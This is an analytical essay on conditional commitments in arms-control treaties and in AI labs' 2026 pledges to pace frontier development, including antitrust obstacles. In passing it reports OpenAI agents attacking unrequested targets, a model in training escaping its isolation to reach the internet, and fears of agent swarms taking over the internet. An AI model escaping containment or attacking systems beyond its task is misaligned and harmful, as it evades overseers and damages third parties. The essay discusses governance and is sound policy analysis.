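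Kyoto's threshold was also weighted, but the weights gave Russia unusual power. The United States produced about 36% of the industrialized countries' emissions in 1990. UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005) explains that when President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries could reach 55% only with Russia, which had 17%. When Russia ratified the protocol, it warned of serious economic consequences and noted that the protocol could take effect only if it joined, according to its declaration in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Six months earlier, the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin had said that this would help the protocol's chances.

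The Kyoto Protocol's participation threshold applied only to its entry into force. Canada ratified in December 2002, when it was still uncertain whether the threshold would be met, and gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The protocol stayed in force for everyone else. A party that joined only because others had joined would want the threshold to keep applying, so that its own obligations would lapse if too many partners left.

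The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a commitment can stall when any one of many states can block it. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on its list have ratified, according to the CTBTO, which is preparing to run it. If each of the 44 independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10%. By August 2026, 179 states had ratified (Gungor 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*), but nine of the required 44 had not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

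Yet countries have nearly stopped testing nuclear weapons. They have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since the treaty opened for signature. The other nuclear powers have held back voluntarily, probably in part because computer simulations gave them less need to test. So most of the restraint an agreement was meant to secure can happen even if the agreement misses its threshold for thirty years. Voluntary restraint is easier to abandon, though, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

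The nuclear weapons ban has the opposite weakness, because it took effect without the states whose weapons it was meant to eliminate. Its negotiators required only that fifty states join, so fifty states without nuclear weapons were enough. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 full members and another 26 signatories. None of the nine nuclear powers planned to attend its first review conference, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то*, and most were expanding their arsenals.

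An AI agreement would need a threshold that included the leaders without giving dozens of others a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats the participation of both leading countries as essential. Negotiators could instead follow the Montreal Protocol and require signatures from companies that own, say, two-thirds of the computing power used for training. They would have to update the shares often. Figures for chemical consumption in 1986 were still useful in 1989, but a company could go from a small share of computing power to a large one in less than three years.

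### Limits that rise if outsiders build

A threshold protects members from having to act alone at the start, but not from an outsider catching up later. Naval powers between the world wars dealt with this risk through escalator clauses, which let members exceed their limits if outsiders built too much.

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on smaller warships that France and Italy rejected. Article 21 (text in the National Library of New Zealand) let any of the three build more if it thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. That country had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add a proportionate amount. US State Department records show that in 1936 the three used this article and another to keep existing tonnage.

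The next treaty, signed by the United States, Britain and France in March 1936, had a more precise trigger. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any country that had signed the 1922 Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan had walked out of the talks and did not accept it, so the limit rose.

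Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns to avoid delaying its new battleships, and it kept them. The United States had waited and switched to 16-inch guns. An AI developer could end up in Britain's position if it planned a smaller training run to stay within a limit that rose after a competitor refused to sign.

The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and this limit did not rise automatically, as the Navy General Board, a naval history site, points out. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building anything larger, and Japan would not say. The three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons in a protocol signed on 30 June 1938. By then Japan had been building the *Yamato* for months, a battleship that would displace about 65,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. American intelligence underestimated the ship for most of the war.

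*London Naval Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the 1936 treaty powerless without Japan, Germany and Italy. The treaty couldn't slow the arms race, but its clauses let the three members respond to Japan without leaving the treaty or losing track of one another's plans, since each still had to announce a new warship at least four months before starting it. Such terms have some value to a government that fears being left weaker than an outsider. An AI agreement could cap the computing power in a training run and raise the cap if a named outsider exceeded it. Members would need good information about that outsider's training runs.

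Another option is to let members leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that NATO countries and China cap training runs, and a country outside the agreement then obtains enough chips to reach the cap. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically catch up. An escalator clause seems less drastic, since members could match the outsider and keep the rest of the agreement.

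### Conditions proposed for AI

Some well-known conditional promises about AI do not depend on other parties. One example is the if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must delay the model until specified protections are in place.

In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a non-expert a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer of such a model could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

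The company usually sets the condition and tests for it, though Karnofsky hopes that outside auditors and regulators will take over much of the checking. If no model ever meets the condition, the company only has to pay for the tests. He thinks this makes the commitment acceptable both to people who expect dangerous models soon and to people who don't expect them at all.

A promise of this kind does nothing to reassure a company that its competitors will hold back. Karnofsky acknowledges that responsible developers could end up bound while others rush ahead, and he suggests that early commitments include an escape clause. It would let a company stop complying if someone who was not complying was "close to building more capable models than ours". The clause makes the commitment depend on what others do, but it is easy to abuse. The company decides for itself what "close" means, and with competitors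 a few months behind, it could almost always claim that one of them was close.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a commitment that includes other developers from the start. When one company's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that company stops developing and releasing it, and the others stop work on similar models. They all resume once the model has reached a safety standard. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

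| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

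In every version, developers pause only if a model fails the tests. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing, which is the hardest part to agree on. They found the shared auditor particularly promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and seemed more realistic than a law. A contract between developers could include penalties, but a company might pay the fine rather than pause. The contract could also raise problems under competition law.

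The scheme creates a new risk for the leading developers. Alaga and Schuett note that if developers used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A shared auditor would make that harder. Alaga and Schuett also suspect that developers would accept an auditor with so much power only if their main competitors did too. The basic contract with the auditor has no such participation threshold, but one would be simple to add. Each developer could sign separately with the auditor, on terms that took effect only when a stated list of competitors had also signed.

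In May 2026 a proposal on an online forum, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, applied a threshold to employees instead of companies. A researcher would promise to stop work on more capable models for at least *K* months if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs" promised the same. The proposal leaves both numbers open but suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

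The organizers would survey researchers about what they might accept, then set the condition. A website would check that signers worked where they said they did and publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. It would publish the signers' names only if the pledge reached its threshold. This secrecy protects people who fear being the only one at their company to speak up. But the proposal offers no way to confirm where someone works without risking that the employer finds out, and no way to check that signers stop.

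Requiring signatures from every company also creates the same problem as the test ban, on a smaller scale. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of producing enough signers, the chance that all seven would do so is 21%. The chance could be far lower in practice, since Chinese researchers might face trouble with their government, and foreign workers in the United States who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. A reader of the proposal objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve less.

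If the pledge never reached its threshold, nobody would have to stop work. According to the proposal, even this would be useful, because it would show governments that they can't rely on researchers to restrain the industry. But researchers might just as easily have stayed away because they feared for their jobs or doubted the website's confidentiality. The letter that lab employees sent to Washington in July asked much less of its signers because, as The Decoder pointed out, it did not call for a stop or a pause.

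### When "we will if they will" means no

A company that doesn't want to stop can still promise to stop if everyone else does, as long as it is confident that someone won't. It then looks responsible while it keeps racing. If its partner never signs, its payoff is 2 whether or not it made the promise, so others learn little from the promise about what the company wants.

American climate policy shows how hard it can be to tell a sincere condition from a disguised refusal. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that didn't also require developing countries to limit their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol didn't require that, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, China and India submitted plans to limit their emissions. The United States joined, withdrew, rejoined and then moved to withdraw again, as Finke recounts. Some American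 leaders were evidently sincere about the condition, while others would have refused whatever China did. A company's position could change in the same way under a new chief executive or a new board majority.

Some conditional promises hold without a treaty. When Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban, it said it would not test as long as the United States did not, and neither has openly tested since. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that a Russian diplomat repeated in November 2026 that Moscow would respond to any American test with "adequate and proportionate" measures. The trigger is fairly clear, since monitoring stations can detect most nuclear explosions. But each government judges for itself whether the other has tested. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and a government looking for an excuse could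 use such an accusation to justify its own test.

A party that means to honour a conditional commitment should name the event that triggers it, someone else to judge whether the event has happened, and a date. For example, a developer could promise not to start any training run above a certain size after 1 July if two named competitors make the same promise by 1 June and an agreed auditor confirms that they have. Everyone would then know whether the developer had broken its promise or a competitor had refused to join. If either competitor refused, the developer would be free of its promise on 2 June.

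The gun clause of 1936 comes close to this. It had a trigger and a deadline, and it hardly needed a judge because nobody could dispute whether Japan had accepted the limit. Karnofsky's escape clause has a vague trigger, no outside judge and no deadline. The researchers' pledge would have a trigger once someone set the numbers, and the website could show whether it had been met. But without a deadline, the pledge could stay open for years, and early signers might change jobs before it took effect.

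Even a condition with a clear trigger and an impartial judge can be one that nobody expects to be met. In June 1996, India announced that it would not sign the nuclear test ban treaty. Britain, China and Russia still insisted that India be on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. They may have sincerely believed that a ban without India was not worth having, but a government that wanted the treaty to fail could have asked for the same list.

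## What leading AI companies have promised if their rivals do the same

Since 2018, leading AI companies have made safety promises that depend on what their rivals do. Under some of these promises a company would slow down if its rivals did, while under others it could drop a precaution because a rival had never taken it.

### OpenAI's two clauses

In April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's leaders made the promise because they worried that the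 last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

Most developers say they can't stop while they are behind, but OpenAI promised to stop competing with any project that shared its concerns and came close to building AGI first. The other project wouldn't have to slow down. This resembles low enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that don't mind who wins take fewer risks. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified and how close they were to AGI, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

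The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sorts these capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

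TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, drawing on Fortune, described this clause too broadly, as permission to release a "critical risk" model once a competitor had released a similar one. OpenAI would have to confirm the competitor's release, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

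Such a clause has some logic, because refusing to help with a cyberattack protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same help from another company's model. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they block only 65%, if it thought this would add little to the risk. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for every company with such a clause.

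### Anthropic drops one promise and offers another

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their abilities, whatever its rivals did. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

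Anthropic promised instead to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company with a comfortable lead can wait without anyone's help, so it needs no reassurance to keep this promise. The promise also lapses when the race is closest, when every developer has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, warned that removing the fixed threshold could let danger grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were falling behind the models.

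This episode is some of the better evidence for the general claim about reassurance, because a company dropped a restriction it had accepted alone and cited its rivals as the reason. But the promise was also getting harder to keep as models improved, and a company that had simply decided the promise was no longer worth keeping could have given the same explanation.

In June, *When AI builds itself* stated that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That slightly overstates the condition, since Anthropic had asked for several well-funded labs in more than one country, not every rival. But Anthropic had not said which labs would be enough, so it could always point to another whose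 absence mattered.

### What the employees asked for

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement to Washington that Fortune reported. They asked only that Washington back international work on the technical and political means of deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The signers explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown.

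The signers promised nothing themselves, which made the statement easy to sign. They included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; Kaplan and Amodei of Anthropic; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty names on the list, where any others who had signed would probably appear. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are not among the twenty, and neither is anyone else from xAI or anyone from a Chinese developer.

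John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Among the people who build the models, a public list of names from competing companies reduces the suspicion that can lead two well-meaning developers to race. It has less effect on the boards and investors who would have to accept the losses.

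Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI had made a similar request in November 2025, when it said that frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). Neither Schulman nor OpenAI specified what such a mechanism would require a company to do.

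### Seventeen days in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that during the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

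He added that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so he could not see what anyone would have done with the extra time. When no lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed that year, at least one leading developer therefore had a reason to keep going that was unrelated to doubts about the others.

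His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

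Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, but Amodei made no comparable promise about the second. He did not specify a pace of development that Anthropic would keep to if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. He did urge companies to set standards together while governments worked on laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expected this to go better with evaluators in place to check.

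Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier development and said OpenAI, too, would accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk did not mention any policy. The executives now knew that their rivals were willing to talk about slowing down, but not how much they would slow.

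President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal mattered because a federal law would have been the easiest way to reassure every American developer at once.

The administration did accept some restraint. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June it had asked OpenAI, because of security concerns, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A request like this holds back one company's model without giving that company any information about its competitors, so the company may worry more about falling behind.

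On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a configuration error that let it get around its isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized actions.

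The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed the next day. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. In one page they agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
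- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which might later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

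The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company could meet all four commitments and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The signatories gave each other some assurance that they would all check for danger, but no assurance that any of them would wait if they found it. They did create a forum where executives could discuss a limit, sponsored by the president who had just refused a slowdown.

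### The November proposals

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training than it used to, and accepts that these rules delay releases. None of these rules depends on what other developers do.

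Twelve days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what each would require:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
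- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or an approved outside body would test models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A waiting period.** After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
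- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching protections.

The waiting period is the speed limit Amodei had been asking for, meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build a successor. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) notes that the prospects for such a law should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist.

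Anthropic also announced measures of its own. Pretraining of its next model, planned for November, would now begin in January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. When a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research was exempt.

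A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and published its own figures although they were commercially sensitive. It complained of having to make major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

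That complaint is close to a request for reassurance. OpenAI did not say what it would do if it got an answer, what the value of the first threshold was, or who would decide whether a developer had passed it.

### Trigger, judge and date

The companies' promises compare poorly with the standard of a clear trigger, an outside judge and a date.

| Promise | Trigger | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
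| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, 2025: may lower its safeguards | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | OpenAI, which must announce the change | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026: delay development | It leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026: expects to slow or pause | Others near the front verifiably do the same | Nobody named | None |
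| White House accord, September 2026: controls and audits | None needed | An outside auditor, for the safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2026: hold a model at its current stage | The model fails a safety review | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic, 30 November 2026: delay pretraining | Security or alignment falls short | Anthropic | January 2027, or later |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026: safeguards at each threshold | A model reaches a level not yet set | Nobody named | None |

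Only one of the promises has a date, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. None of the promises that depend on rivals has an outside judge. Amodei's proposed law would be much better because it includes a regulator and a waiting period measured in days, but the proposal doesn't bind anyone, including the company making it.

A precise condition would not be very hard to write. For example, Anthropic could promise to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days on 1 March if OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt the same wait by 1 February and an evaluator working inside all three companies confirms it. The obstacles are probably competition law, the difficulty of defining a model that "advances the frontier", and the companies' possible reluctance to be held to such exact terms.

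### Restraint that nobody else had matched

Developers held back several times in 2026 without first being reassured about their rivals, so reassurance is not a strict precondition for restraint. Anthropic withheld Mythos, adopted embedded evaluators and delayed its next model without making any of these steps conditional on what a competitor did. OpenAI stopped training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

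OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra sixteen days after its main competitors had publicly endorsed a slower pace, which may have given it some reassurance. Its first pause is a clearer example of a company pausing without reassurance from rivals, because no competitor had offered to wait for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and had put its largest planned run on hold.

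But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into another company, and it had early evidence that a coming model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its framework required safeguards during development. A company that expects its model to break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps government action, whatever its competitors do. So even a developer that cares only about itself may do best to pause, without needing any reassurance about its rivals.

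The companies seem willing to pause alone for about as long as they can without being overtaken. OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

Anthropic's two waiting periods suggest how much more it might do if it knew that others were bound too. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own before using it in research on its successors. It wants a law that makes every developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and might lengthen it later. But nothing else in the companies' own plans comes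 as close to showing how much less a company will do when it acts alone.

### What the restraint cost

How much competitors can learn from these pauses and delays depends on how much the companies gave up. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. According to Help Net Security, the stricter security rules of August required a lot of engineering work and delayed research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

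Withholding Mythos was probably the step that set Anthropic back the most. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own, but four months is a long time in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart.

The six-week delay is harder to judge. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so outsiders have only the company's word that anything moved. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something.

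Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but they plainly did not panic. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some, but not all, of the lost time.

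Anthropic made other sacrifices that a company acting only for show might have avoided. It had moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and had put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had endorsed a slower pace in September but had never promised to hold those models back, so the releases could disappoint Anthropic without breaking a commitment.

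### A race to the top?

In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", one company's restraint can spread to others without any bargain. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. When someone turns down other employers to join Anthropic for that reason, he asks the recruit to tell those employers why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

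If he is right, the first developer to act needs no reassurance, because competition for staff and customers will push the others to follow. Embedded evaluators are his best example. Anthropic committed to them on its own, Altman followed within hours, and six executives signed the accord 17 days later. But the commitment weakened as it spread. OpenAI's terms gave evaluators less freedom than Anthropic's, and the accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs, including Anthropic, have not delivered the full access they promised.

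The theory also works less well for slowing down than for practices like these. Job applicants may prefer a company that uses outside evaluators, and its customers are no worse off. But if a company releases its best model four months late, its customers are worse off and some will switch to a competitor, so the first developer to slow down loses business.

thezvi makes a further objection, that Anthropic can lead a race to the top only by staying near the front, and so pushes its competitors to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He maintains that his approach has reduced the overall risk, and that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

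Racing does not prove that a developer's calls for a slowdown are insincere, since in an assurance game even a developer that wants a slowdown races while it expects the others to. Harsher critics think the companies ask others to stop them while they speed up, and can point out that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems and that xAI has raised $20 billion to expand its computing power. Support for binding rules is better evidence of whether a developer is sincere. Amodei has asked for a law that would constrain his own company, but this is weaker evidence because he asked when the president was unlikely to sign one.

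thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's November essay comes close to answering. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A perfectly reliable promise from China and every American competitor would address only the first reason, so it might persuade him to accept a longer waiting period but probably not a full pause, which his company had said in June it would expect to consider.

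## Developers behind the leaders and the charge of a cartel

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassures OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since neither would lose its place by holding back. But a company six months behind them wants to catch up, and proof that everyone was complying would not reassure it, because a freeze that everyone obeys preserves the current ranking.

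### What the smaller developers said

Within a week of Amodei's essay, trailing developers had begun to object. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and others accused their US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance, according to Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen's *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered Amodei, "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. He later told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

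If the summer's break-ins came from carelessness at a few American labs, those labs can fix their own security, and Mistral has no reason to wait for them. This argument is weaker when the dangers come from the capabilities themselves, because Mistral's models would have the same capabilities if it caught up.

David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argued that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution.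 Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, recommended being sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own market position.

Amodei proposed slowing development rather than freezing it, but choosing a slowdown over a freeze helps trailing developers less than it seems to. If everyone's pace halves, a developer six months behind needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level.

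Some people at trailing companies want a slowdown to be possible. The chief scientists of Thinking Machines and of Meta's AI division signed the July statement to Washington, although it did not commit them to anything.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how a court might apply it to AI developers:

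1. The law requires an agreement. A company that slows down by its own decision has not made one.
2. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, under a test that lawyers call the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves, or "per se", and hear no justification. Price-fixing is one of these, and limiting output is another.
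3. In a coordinated pause, competing companies would promise one another to hold back products that they could otherwise build and sell. A court could therefore treat the pause as a limit on output.
4. Even a court that weighed the benefits might not count safety as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make their work dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, because the Sherman Act already reflects a decision in favour of competition.

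The labs would have some arguments in their defense. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football games instead of condemning it outright, because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreed rules. It still struck the limit down. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

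The legal risk differs between the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described.

| Version | Legal risk | What it tells a doubtful partner |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses voluntarily | Low, since there is no agreement | Little about what the company will do next |
| Companies make a contract with one another | High, since a court may find it illegal per se | The others have bound themselves |
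| Each company makes a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still halts another's work | The same auditor is checking everyone |
| A law requires the pause | Very low, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Every developer the law covers must stop |

The features that would convince a partner also create legal risk unless a law requires the pause. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties are all evidence of an agreement.

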